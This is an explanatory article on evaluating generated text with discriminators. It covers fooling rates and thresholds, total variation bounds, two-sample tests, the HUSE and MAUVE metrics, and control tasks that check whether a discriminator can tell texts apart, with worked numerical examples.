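# Discriminators as evaluators of generated text: how they are gamed, how they drift, and why held-out human comparison is needed

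## How a discriminator is used to score generated text

A discriminator is a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell machine-written text from human-written text. To evaluate a text generator, researchers mix its output with texts that people wrote, run the discriminator over the mixture, and count how often it labels the machine text as human. The more often this happens, the better the generator's score. The idea came from research on image generation and chatbots in the mid-2010s. Researchers took it up again in 2025 and 2026 to test language models that imitate software users, doctors writing notes and people arguing on social media.

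Discriminators are used because open-ended text has no single right answer. A question about someone's weekend has thousands of acceptable replies, so a grader can't check a reply against an answer key as it would a sum. Older scores still rely on a reference text. BLEU, for example, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in a human-written reference. Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, a review of 94 studies, that BLEU counts "clinical" as a mismatch where the reference has "medical".

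Overlap can therefore be low even when the text is fine. Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write notes on cleft lip and palate operations. BLEU was only 0.14 to 0.19 out of 1, but BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's internal representations of words, was 0.86 to 0.88. A senior surgeon who read thirty of the notes, informally and unblinded, also found them acceptable. In *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents*, a BLEU score of 4.62 out of 100 is even considered a good result, because notes that repeat the wording of real records could leak patients' information.

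People can judge generated text directly, but they are slow and expensive, and their verdicts vary. The human comparison in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) needed 360 recruited participants. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) call human-judgment tests subjective, impossible to scale, and too easy to pass because readers overlook subtle cues. A classifier applies the same criterion to every text and can score as many texts as the evaluator can generate.

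### The procedure

An evaluator first collects reference texts, which are human-written texts of the kind the generator should produce. Pagan and colleagues used replies by users of X, Bluesky and the politics forum on Reddit. The choice of reference texts determines what counts as human, so a model that writes like a good novelist will score badly against a corpus of tweets.

Next the evaluator samples machine texts, ideally for the same prompts that the people answered. Otherwise the discriminator can separate the two classes by topic. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) evaluate user simulators, which are models that play the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant. They trained their discriminators on one real and one simulated conversation for each task. They kept only the user's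 turns because the real and simulated conversations involved different assistants, whose styles alone made the two classes perfectly separable. Pagan and colleagues matched more loosely, comparing the machine replies with an equal number of human messages drawn at random from the same platform.

The evaluator then splits the collection, using most of it for training, often a small part for deciding when to stop training, and the rest for testing. Without this split the score would be worthless, since a large classifier can memorise which training texts came from the machine. In its test of user simulators, *DIAL* (2025) trains each discriminator on 1,600 sessions and tests it on 400.

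Training is ordinary supervised learning. The classifier scores each labeled text, and the training process adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Many evaluators start from BERT or one of its successors, which are language models that read text rather than write it. Others count hand-chosen features and feed the counts to a simpler model. The evaluator then runs the trained discriminator on the unseen texts. Pagan and colleagues repeat the procedure with three random seeds, average the accuracies, and interpret a result close to 50% as successful mimicry.

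### Accuracy, fooling rate and threshold

Suppose the test set holds 500 human and 500 machine texts, and the discriminator labels 350 of the human texts and 400 of the machine texts correctly. Its accuracy, the share of all texts with the right label, is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. The other 100 machine texts passed as human, so the fooling rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. And 150 human texts received the label "machine", which makes a false-alarm rate of 30%. When the two classes are equally large, one equation ties these numbers together:

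accuracy = 1 − (fooling rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

Here the accuracy is 1 − (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.75. A fooling rate means little on its own. By the same equation, a judge (any program or person evaluating the text) that calls everything machine-written has a fooling rate of zero but an accuracy of 50%, which is chance.

In an evaluation of *LusoClin* (2026), a collection of synthetic clinical notes in European Portuguese, human judges called only 9% of the synthetic notes real, but they also called 67% of the genuine notes synthetic. Judges with those rates would be right 62% of the time on equal numbers of both. The 9% alone would therefore make them seem much better at telling the two apart than they were. The counts are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

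The fooling rate also depends on a choice by the evaluator. A discriminator's raw output is usually a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a person wrote the text, and the evaluator picks the threshold from which a text counts as human. Let the counts above come from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds, with figures invented for illustration, might then give this:

| Threshold for "human" | Human texts correct | Machine texts correct | Accuracy | Fooling rate | False-alarm rate |
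|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 450 | 250 | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 350 | 400 | 75% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 475 | 67.5% | 5% | 60% |

The generator's text is the same in every row, but its fooling rate ranges from 5% to 50%. Gul and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting the average probability instead of a count of labels.

A common alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines it, for computer logs, as the probability that a randomly drawn real item scores higher than a randomly drawn synthetic one. AUROC needs no threshold. Random scores give 0.5, and a discriminator that ranks every human text above every machine text gets 1. AUROC is also less misleading than accuracy when the classes are unequal in size, since a discriminator that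 labels everything "machine" is 90% accurate on a set of 900 machine texts and 100 human texts.

### Four kinds of judge

Different discriminators can give the same texts very different scores, in large part because they were trained on different text. Li and Jurafsky (2016) encountered this problem with a related classifier in *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence*. They trained it to distinguish real passages from passages in which they had replaced one sentence with a random one. It reached 96% accuracy on a narrow set of news reports but did much worse on open-domain text. They attributed the weaker result to the training examples, which covered only a tiny part of the ways a passage can go wrong.

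A specific discriminator is trained on the output of the one generator under evaluation. It is usually the hardest discriminator to fool because its training data contain many examples of that generator's habits. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each combination of subject area and underlying model, each based on 19 measurements of how a user behaves in conversation. But these classifiers were trained on a default simulator and then used to guide the search for new, more realistic simulated users, so they were no longer specific to the text they were scoring.

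A pooled discriminator is trained on text from many generators. Gul and colleagues built one from all the simulators in their study and found it generally less strict than discriminators trained on a single generator, which makes sense because it has to cover many styles of machine text at once. It also scores every generator by the same standard, whereas scores from separate generator-specific discriminators are not strictly comparable.

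An off-the-shelf, general-purpose detector has not been trained on the evaluation's data. Gul and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial product that distinguishes human writing from AI assistants' writing. Its independence is useful, but simulated users do not write like assistants, and Pangram works poorly on short messages, so the team had to join each user's messages until they passed 100 words. One simulator, UserLM-2.0, scored 9.4 out of 100 with its specific discriminator, 36.1 with the pooled one and 59.2 with Pangram.

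The last kind is the prompted judge, a language model given written instructions but no training for the task. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), GPT-4o reads two conversations and picks the one with the real user. Such judges tend to favour one position, so GPT-4o judges every pair twice, with the order swapped. The ideal accuracy is again 50%. Accuracy far below 50% is as much a sign of difference as accuracy far above it, because the judge is still separating the two kinds of conversation but mislabelling them. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash grades each note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities and also states whether the note appears synthetic. Prompted judges are easy to set up, but Gul and colleagues consider them ill-suited to measuring naturalness, because the way a population of users writes is a property of a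 whole corpus and can't be spelled out in an instruction.

### Where the method came from

The idea of a discriminator goes back to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a person who exchanges text with it cannot tell it from a human. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) begins its history of dialogue systems with this test. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues replaced the person with a neural network, the discriminator, which learns to separate real data from the output of a second network, the generator. The generator learns to make the discriminator err, and training alternates between the two.

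Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what the best possible discriminator does against a fixed generator. For an item x, it outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability of x among the real data and p_g(x) its probability among the generator's outputs. An item three times as likely in the real data as in the output gets 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two probabilities agree everywhere and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every item. That is the theoretical ground for treating 50% as the ideal.

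Their experiments used images. The method was hard to apply to text because training depends on small continuous adjustments to the generator's output, and a text generator picks whole words, which can't be adjusted that way. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, saw that this difficulty affects training but not testing, so they used the discriminator only for evaluation. They introduced the "adversarial error", the gap between 50% and the discriminator's accuracy.

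Two models filled in the last fifth of sentences from a large collection of e-books, mostly fiction. One was a standard recurrent language model, which writes word by word, and the other was a variational autoencoder, which first forms a representation of the whole sentence. The evaluation used 320,000 sentences, half of them intact and half with machine-written endings, in an 80/10/10 split. One discriminator registered only which words occurred, while the other, a recurrent network, read them in order. Against the recurrent language model, they had adversarial errors of 28.3 and 38.9 points respectively, or accuracies of about 78% and 89%. Against the autoencoder, the errors were 22.4 and 35.6.

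The autoencoder therefore scored better with both discriminators. By a conventional measure, the probability assigned by a separate language model, the recurrent model did very slightly better, because it often ended sentences with stock phrases such as "he said". Each such ending is probable on its own, but a discriminator trained on thousands of examples can detect that they occur too often. Kannan and Vinyals applied this kind of evaluation to chatbots in 2016, followed by Li and colleagues in 2017.

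### Present uses, and the inference behind them

User simulators are now one of the main applications of discriminator scoring. Developers who test an assistant on simulated users want them to behave like real ones, but ordinary assistants simulate users poorly because they write polished, exhaustive messages, while real users are brief. Discriminators are also used to score synthetic clinical text, which researchers need because privacy rules prevent them from accessing most real notes. In social science, researchers simulate populations of social media users. Pagan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on this task. Their discriminator's accuracy never fell below 85% when the prompt described the user's persona, and better prompting, fine-tuning and selection among candidate replies reduced it only to about 70 to 80%.

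Some researchers in these fields use human judges instead of classifiers. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tests whether people can tell real Reddit discussions from generated ones. Human judges and a discriminator can disagree without either being wrong, because a person reads only a few texts while a discriminator has trained on a great many. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) describes machine-written posts that are plausible individually but differ systematically from human posts.

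All these uses, when they treat the score as a measure of quality, infer that text is good because it is hard to detect. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) makes this inference openly for structured patient records and calls an accuracy near 0.5 the ideal. The inference can fail in several ways. An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the discriminator is weak. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the discriminator that ignored word order was 10 to 13 points less accurate than the other one on the same sentences. High accuracy may not mean the text is bad, because the discriminator may be relying on text length or a formatting quirk that no reader would mind. A generator trained against a discriminator can learn to exploit its blind spots instead of learning to write. Scores from different years may also not be comparable, because generators, detectors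 and people's own writing change.

Even a sound discriminator measures only how closely generated text resembles its reference text, so a high score indicates quality only if the reference text is good. When Pagan and colleagues chose the settings that made replies hardest to detect, the replies became less similar in meaning to what the real users had said. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Toxicity was among the features that best distinguished generated messages from real ones on all three platforms. A generator could therefore raise its score by being as abusive as real users, which would make it simulate them more faithfully but would be a flaw in a customer-service agent.

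## What the score means when the discriminator is perfect

A trained discriminator's accuracy depends on both how much the generated text differs from human text and how well the discriminator detects the difference. We can separate these factors by imagining a discriminator that nobody could improve. Its accuracy would depend only on the texts, and statistics has an exact formula for it.

### The best possible rule

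Let p_h(x) be the probability that a person answers a given prompt with the text x, and p_g(x) the probability that the generator does. Suppose human and machine texts are equally common, and the discriminator has access to both probabilities for every possible text, which no real discriminator does. By the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, a person is more likely than the generator to have written x whenever p_h(x) is greater than p_g(x), so the discriminator should label x human. If the two probabilities are equal, either label will do.

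Even this rule makes mistakes, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds them up text by text. The discriminator always picks the likelier source, so it errs when x came from the less likely one. That happens with probability ½ min(p_h(x), p_g(x)). Summed over all texts, the smallest possible error is half the overlap between the two distributions. What remains after subtracting the overlap from 1 is the total variation distance, TV:

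TV = ½ Σ |p_h(x) − p_g(x)|

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

The total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the best possible accuracy is 50%, to 1, when no text can come from both sources and the best possible accuracy is 100%. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) describes TV more concretely as the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

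Here is an invented example. A colleague asks about the weekend, and there are only four possible replies.

| Reply | Human probability | Generator probability | Difference | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, thanks" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | machine |
| "Not bad" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | either |
| "Too short" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | human |
| "We moved house" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | human |

The differences add up to 0.6, so TV is 0.3 and the best accuracy is 65%. Counting the correct labels gives the same answer. If the discriminator labels "Not bad" human, it correctly labels 70% of the machine replies and 60% of the human ones. If it labels "Not bad" machine, it correctly labels all the machine replies and 30% of the human ones. Both average 65%, but the fooling rate is 30% in the first case and zero in the second.

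Every reply this generator gives is one that people give too, and often. Its only fault is that it never says anything else.

### Why readers miss a lack of variety

A person who sees a single reply can't detect that fault, because "Good, thanks" is a human thing to say and the reader can't know that the generator says it too often. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives an extreme case. Suppose people choose evenly from some set of sentences. One generator does the same, while another always repeats a single sentence from the set. A reader who accepts any sentence in the set as human will be right half the time against both generators, although the first is perfect and the second is useless.

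A reader who judges replies by how typical they sound can do worse than guessing. In the weekend example, such a reader might label the two common replies human and the two rare ones machine. They would then accept every machine reply and reject 30% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 35%.

The fault is easier to detect from several replies by the same source. The best rule is then to answer "human" if either of the rare replies appears and "machine" otherwise. This rule fails only when a person gives just the two common replies, which has probability 0.7ⁿ for n independent replies. Its accuracy is 1 − 0.7ⁿ/2, which is 65% for one reply, 75.5% for two, 91.6% for five and 98.6% for ten.

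Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that this holds in general. Unless the two distributions are identical, the total variation distance between groups of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With a distance of 0.1, no discriminator that sees one text at a time can have an AUROC above about 0.6, but a social media account may supply hundreds of posts to judge together. The argument requires that all the texts come from one source, and texts that depend on one another may add less evidence than independent ones. Longer texts can help for a similar reason, and in *DIAL* the discriminators grew more accurate as conversations went on. Schnell cautions that extra text can't make the best discriminator worse but isn't guaranteed to make it better.

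A trained discriminator avoids the reader's problem in another way. It may label texts one at a time, but training on thousands of the generator's outputs gives it some information about p_g. The discriminators of Bowman and colleagues could therefore penalise a model for ending too many sentences with "he said", even though no single "he said" is suspicious.

### A real discriminator gives a lower bound

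Nobody knows p_h or p_g for all possible texts, so evaluators have to make do with a discriminator that falls short of the best. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, start from the fact that no discriminator's true error can be smaller than the best possible error. Rearranged, this gives

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

The discriminator in the last section's invented example had an accuracy of 75% at a threshold of 0.5, so TV must be at least 0.5. Its accuracies at the other two thresholds were 70% and 67.5%, which give lower bounds of 0.4 and 0.35. The three results are consistent because they are all lower bounds on the same unknown TV, and the highest is the most informative.

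The inequality concerns accuracy on an unlimited supply of fresh texts, which a finite test set can overstate by chance. Michel and Näf therefore subtract an allowance for sampling error. In the example, the discriminator correctly classified 70% of 500 human texts and 80% of 500 machine texts. The standard error of the sum of those two rates is √(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 0.027. Subtracting 1.645 times this for 95% confidence lowers the bound from 0.50 to about 0.455. The evaluator has to fix the threshold before looking at the test set, because trying many and keeping the best would exaggerate the difference. Michel and Näf also offer a more complicated estimator that corrects for such a search.

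High accuracy on unseen texts proves that the distributions of human and generated text differ, but low accuracy could mean either that they are close or that the discriminator is poor.

A simulation by Michel and Näf shows that a classifier's accuracy can be close to 50% even when two distributions differ. They drew 10,000 points from one distribution and 10,000 from a second that was identical except that 1% of its points came from a different distribution. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, correctly classified 49.9% of the points at the usual threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second distribution and 13 from the first, a gap that chance would very rarely produce, but its accuracy was still only 50.3%. Even a perfect discriminator could not have exceeded 50.5%, because the true distance between the two distributions was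 at most 0.01.

Tao and colleagues are more hopeful about low accuracy, suggesting that two distributions can be considered similar if no classifier yields a large bound. They also prove that the bound approaches the true distance as the data grow, provided that both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped in many dimensions) or belong to a related family, and that the classifier is of a matching type. For text, nobody knows what the matching type would be. If several strong and varied discriminators fail, that is still some evidence that the distributions are similar, but it doesn't set a bound on how far apart they could be.

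Judgments by people have the same limit. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation for the same user profile and had to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose language model, 61.8% when it had only basic fine-tuning, and 49.5% when it was the full system, TRACER-7B. The paper calls the 49.5% result "human-level indistinguishability". With 500 sampled sessions, the margin of error is more than four percentage points either way. More importantly, the figure reflects only what these annotators could notice in one pair at a time, so a simulator that gave every user the same few believable moods could get the same result.

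Choosing between two texts is also a slightly different task from labelling one. A judge who knows that exactly one of the pair is human can use each text as evidence about the other. In the weekend example, the best possible accuracy rises from 65% for single texts to 69.5% for pairs, so the formula for single texts does not apply to an accuracy measured on pairs.

### The classifier two-sample test

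Training a discriminator and checking whether it beats chance is a form of two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two collections of data could have come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the version that uses a classifier. This version measures the trained classifier's accuracy on unseen data as usual, then also calculates how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high.

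If human and generated text have identical distributions, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so its accuracy on n test texts has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 texts, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy above about 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100 texts, that threshold is about 58%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If a discriminator's true accuracy is 55%, a test on 100 texts has only about a 26% chance of giving a significant result by their formula, while a test on 1,000 has about a 94% chance. A finding of "no significant difference from chance" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists. But testing on more texts leaves fewer for training the discriminator.

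In very large studies, by contrast, a test with a flexible enough classifier will nearly always find a difference, however trivial, because two samples of real data almost never come from exactly the same distribution. Michel and Näf therefore recommend reporting a lower bound on TV alongside the test result. The bound is more useful than the test result for evaluating a generator, since hardly anyone expects a generator to match human writing exactly.

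### A difference is not a defect

Total variation (TV) distance measures how differently two distributions assign probability, whether or not the difference matters. Suppose a generator reproduces human replies exactly, except that it always puts two spaces after a full stop. If every reply contains a full stop and the human writers never use two spaces, TV is 1 and the best discriminator is always right, even though readers would be no worse off.

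Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a set of image generators on photographs of bedrooms and faces, some for a single pass over the data and some for 200, and then tested the output against real photographs. When the tests worked directly on pixels, they separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every generator, good or bad, so the scores couldn't be used to rank the generators. The tests could tell the images apart because all the generated ones contained faint checkerboard-like patterns.

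One remedy, tried on images, is to give the discriminator the features that a network trained on natural photographs extracts from each image, instead of the pixels. The tests could then tell better generators from worse ones. Evaluators of text can do something similar, for example by standardising the spacing first. With either change, the bound covers only the information the discriminator receives. Removing information can shrink the measured distance but never increase it, so low accuracy is even weaker evidence that the two distributions match.

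Whether a habit is harmless also depends on how the text is used. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, features of communication style and pacing, such as the share of short messages, contributed most to distinguishing real users from simulated ones. This difference would hardly matter in sample dialogues for a textbook, but it matters when the simulated users test an assistant that must cope with terse people.

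The reverse case is more worrying. A medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1% of its replies, and otherwise answers exactly as good doctors do, has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01 from those doctors. The best possible discriminator is right only 50.5% of the time, so the chatbot's score is nearly perfect.

Matching human text also doesn't make a generator's text correct. Suppose people answer a factual question correctly 80% of the time, and a generator always answers correctly, in the same words people use. The best discriminator labels every wrong answer human and every right answer machine, and is accurate 60% of the time. A worse generator that made the same mistakes as people, at the same rate, would lower that accuracy to the ideal 50%. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the reference could be what experts would write instead of ordinary human text. Using expert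 text helps to the extent that the experts are right.

Two studies of user simulators show that resembling real users is different from succeeding in other ways. *ToolTurns* (2026) used a language model to grade simulated and reference users with the same instructions, and the simulated users scored higher on average, 0.851 against 0.772. They tended to be wordier and more cooperative, and they asked more follow-up questions, which the grading instructions reward. The paper warns against treating the gap as proof that the simulated users are more human. On contextual awareness and clarity, the two qualities least sensitive to length, the scores were within 0.03 of each other.

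*DIAL* reports a result in the other direction on MultiWOZ, a collection of task-oriented conversations between crowd workers who followed set scripts. Three rounds of training brought the user simulator's messages closer to the human ones, while its task completion rate fell from 98.3% to 93.0%. The evaluation software counted a task as complete when the simulator reported it complete. The drop may well be an improvement, since an unrealistic simulated user tends to accept whatever the assistant does.

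### HUSE: approaching the optimum with two numbers

Hashimoto and colleagues tried to get close to the perfect discriminator without training one on raw text. Their measure is called HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation, and its ideal value is twice the best discriminator's error, which equals 1 − TV. A generator identical to the reference would get 1, one that the best discriminator always catches would get 0, and the weekend example would get 0.7. (A footnote in the paper leaves the ½ out of the definition of TV, but the proof in its appendix includes it.)

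The best possible discriminator compares only two numbers, the probability p_h(x) that a person would write the text x and the probability p_g(x) that the generator would. We can get p_g from the generator, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence, including one that a person wrote. We have to estimate p_h by asking people how common a sentence is, and averaging many readers' answers may give a good estimate even though a single reader's answer is unreliable.

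For the HUSE score, 20 crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was, on a scale up to 5, and their ratings were averaged. In a check of this method, average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often sentences occurred in a large collection of Reddit comments. Each sentence became a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its log probability under the generator divided by its length. Each task had 100 reference sentences and 100 generated ones. A simple classifier used the 16 points nearest to each point to guess whether its sentence was reference or generated. The HUSE score is twice the classifier's error rate.

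A second score, HUSE-Q, uses only the ratings and measures quality as readers see it. If the score drops further when the generator's probabilities are added, the drop must be due to something readers can't see, and the paper attributes it to a lack of diversity. The diversity score, HUSE-D, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

The most informative results concern temperature, a setting that controls how random a generator's word choices are. At a temperature of 1, the generator picks words with the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures make the most likely words even more likely, so the output is more predictable and repetitive.

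| Task | Temperature | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) | Total (HUSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Reddit replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Reddit replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the summarisation task, the generator read the opening of a news story and wrote its headline. The scores, converted into accuracies, show that a discriminator with only the human ratings fell from 71% to 54%, close to chance, when the temperature was lowered. One that also had the generator's probabilities rose from 73.5% to 87%. The lower temperature made the generated headlines nearly indistinguishable from human ones by ratings alone, but easier to detect when the probabilities were included.

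For example, the human headline for a story about a sacked football executive said that the Buffalo Bills had shaken up their "front office", while the generator's said more literally that the team had sacked its president and general manager. The raters gave both 4.3. But "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those jobs, so the human headline was far less probable under the generator, and that low probability identified it as human.

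With 200 sentences per task, HUSE has a standard error of roughly 0.05 or 0.06. The fall from 0.53 to 0.26 is much too large to be noise, but the fall from 0.56 to 0.49 for Reddit replies could be. A lower HUSE score also isn't always a reason to prefer the higher temperature. A newspaper that needs one good headline for each story may need only the lower temperature, and Hashimoto and colleagues accept that some tasks need only quality. The lower temperature doesn't suit someone simulating a population of users, because a simulation that leaves out the unusual users is a bad one.

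HUSE is still only an upper bound on the score the best discriminator would give. Human ratings approximate p_h, and a discriminator with imperfect information makes more errors than the best one, so apart from sampling error HUSE can overrate a generator but not underrate it. Like any discriminator's accuracy, it can show that a generator is poor but not that it is good. It does improve on human ratings alone, because it includes them.

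HUSE is also demanding to run. Ten raters per sentence were enough for a story-writing task where the generated text was easy to spot, but the headlines needed more than 20. The evaluator must also be able to get the generator's probability for sentences that people wrote, which rules out any model that returns only text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that many generators discard all but the most likely words at each step, so a good deal of human text has a probability of exactly zero, and it is unclear how HUSE should handle that.

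### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues designed a measure, also called MAUVE, that needs only samples of text. It covers the same two failures: generated text that people would hardly ever write, and human text that the generator can't produce. The usual tool for comparing distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of how much likelier each text is under one distribution than under the other. In the weekend example it is infinite in one direction, because the generator never produces "Too short". MAUVE avoids this by comparing each distribution with mixtures of the two. Varying the proportions of the mixture changes the two errors, which trace out a curve. The score is the area under this curve, and it ranges from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

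MAUVE uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, sorts these lists into clusters (500 by default), and compares how often human and machine texts fall into each cluster. It doesn't require training a discriminator for each generator. In tests with versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the MAUVE score was 0.02 when the model always chose the most likely next word, 0.88 with ordinary sampling, and 0.94 when sampling excluded the least likely words. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the ranking by MAUVE had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which text was more human-like. MAUVE's correlations with the accuracy of trained discriminators were 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories.

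Those correlations come from generators of very different quality, which are easier to rank than two good ones. Clustering also discards any difference between texts in the same cluster. A high MAUVE score therefore doesn't guarantee that generated text matches real text either. In *DIAL*, the trained simulators of mental-health users scored between 0.96 and 0.98, but discriminators that read the whole conversation could still tell them from real users well above chance. MAUVE compared single messages there, so a pattern spread over many turns could not affect the score.

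## Checking that the discriminator can tell texts apart

An accuracy near 50% can come from an excellent generator or from a discriminator that is only guessing, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests user simulators with a measure called Turing distance, the gap in percentage points between a prompted judge's accuracy and 50%. Zero is the ideal, but a judge that only guesses would also produce a gap near zero. When Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, the gaps were 42.3 and 46.7 points, so the judge could clearly separate their conversations from real ones.

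### Control tasks with known answers

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) proposed testing the discriminator itself. They trained chatbots on film subtitles and scored them by "adversarial success", or AdverSuc, which is 1 minus the discriminator's accuracy. The ideal score is 0.5, and a chatbot scores 0 if the discriminator makes no mistakes. The paper also describes AdverSuc as the share of cases in which the chatbot fools the discriminator, but that share is the fooling rate, which leaves out false alarms.

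Researchers normally check a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, where higher is better. That check isn't enough here, because nobody knows how high the accuracy should be. Li and colleagues therefore devised four control tasks whose right answers they knew in advance. The table lists them, with invented results for one discriminator.

| Control task | Perfect AdverSuc | Accuracy (invented) | AdverSuc | Deviation |
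|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues against human dialogues | 0.5 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Machine dialogues against machine dialogues | 0.5 | 47% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Human dialogues against random utterances | 0 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Human dialogues against dialogues whose reply is the line after the true reply | 0 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The last task is probably the hardest. Suppose a film has the lines "Where were you last night?", "At the cinema" and "Which film?" The altered dialogue leaves out the second line. The topic and style still fit, so the discriminator has to detect that "Which film?" doesn't answer the question.

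The evaluator reliability error (ERE) is the average of the four deviations, and lower is better. Here it is (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.19 + 0.42) / 4 = 0.165.

Li and colleagues tried four designs. A support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, had an ERE of 0.232 when its only input was which words occurred. A neural network that joined representations of the separate sentences had an ERE of 0.209. A hierarchical network, which encodes each utterance and then the sequence of utterances, had 0.193. The best result, 0.152, came from a support vector machine that combined the hierarchical network's representations with word features, the probability of the reply given the message, and the probability of the message given the reply. They still used the hierarchical network to score their chatbots because it was a single system trained end to end.

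These errors are large compared with what guessing would get. A coin flip has deviations of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for an ERE of 0.25. The word-based classifier was barely better than that, and the best design reduced the error by only about two fifths compared with guessing.

The average is so easy to do well on because random guessing passes half of the tasks. When both classes come from the same source, any classifier should be right about 50% of the time on fresh texts, however good or bad it is. A result far from 50% on these first two tasks can reveal a fault in the procedure, such as copies of the same dialogue in the training and test sets, but a result near 50% is no evidence of skill. On the other two tasks, the target of 100% is slightly too high. A random utterance such as "I don't know" can follow almost any line, so even a perfect discriminator would fall short. Reporting the four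 results separately is more informative than averaging them.

### A high score for incoherent replies

Li and colleagues acknowledged that none of their control tasks required the discriminator to tell machine text from other text. Machine text appeared only in the second task, where it made up both sides of the comparison.

The gap mattered when they compared ways of choosing words. Most of their chatbots chose likely words, either one at a time (greedy decoding) or by comparing several likely sequences (beam search). Another used sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities.

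| System | AdverSuc | Machine-versus-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Candidates re-ranked by how well the reply predicts the message | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Penalty on replies that are likely after any message | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, one reward per word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

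Sampling had an AdverSuc of 0.372, almost four times the next-best score, but its replies were sometimes irrelevant, incoherent or ungrammatical. In answer to a line about doctors testing Sammy's response to conditioning, it produced "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Sampling probably scored high because the other systems overused stock phrases, which a discriminator easily learns to recognize. Sampling avoided these phrases, and the discriminator was poor at detecting irrelevance.

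Li and colleagues therefore added the check in the last column. It measures how accurately a discriminator separates a chatbot's replies from human replies drawn at random, regardless of the conversation. A higher score is better, because a relevant reply should differ from a random one. The sampling system scored 0.679, while the others scored between 0.880 and 0.953. The discriminator had trouble telling the sampling system's replies from random ones as well as from real ones.

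A high result on this check doesn't prove that replies are relevant, however. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything is easy to distinguish from random human replies because it is so monotonous. The proper yardstick is how well the same discriminator separates real human replies from random ones, since a perfect chatbot would get exactly that figure. The paper doesn't give it, but the ERE of 0.193 limits it. The four deviations must add up to 0.772, and the fourth can't exceed 0.5 unless the discriminator did worse than guessing. If the first two tasks went perfectly, the third deviation was at least 0.272, which means an accuracy of at most about 73%. (Any error on the first two tasks would raise this ceiling by the same amount.)

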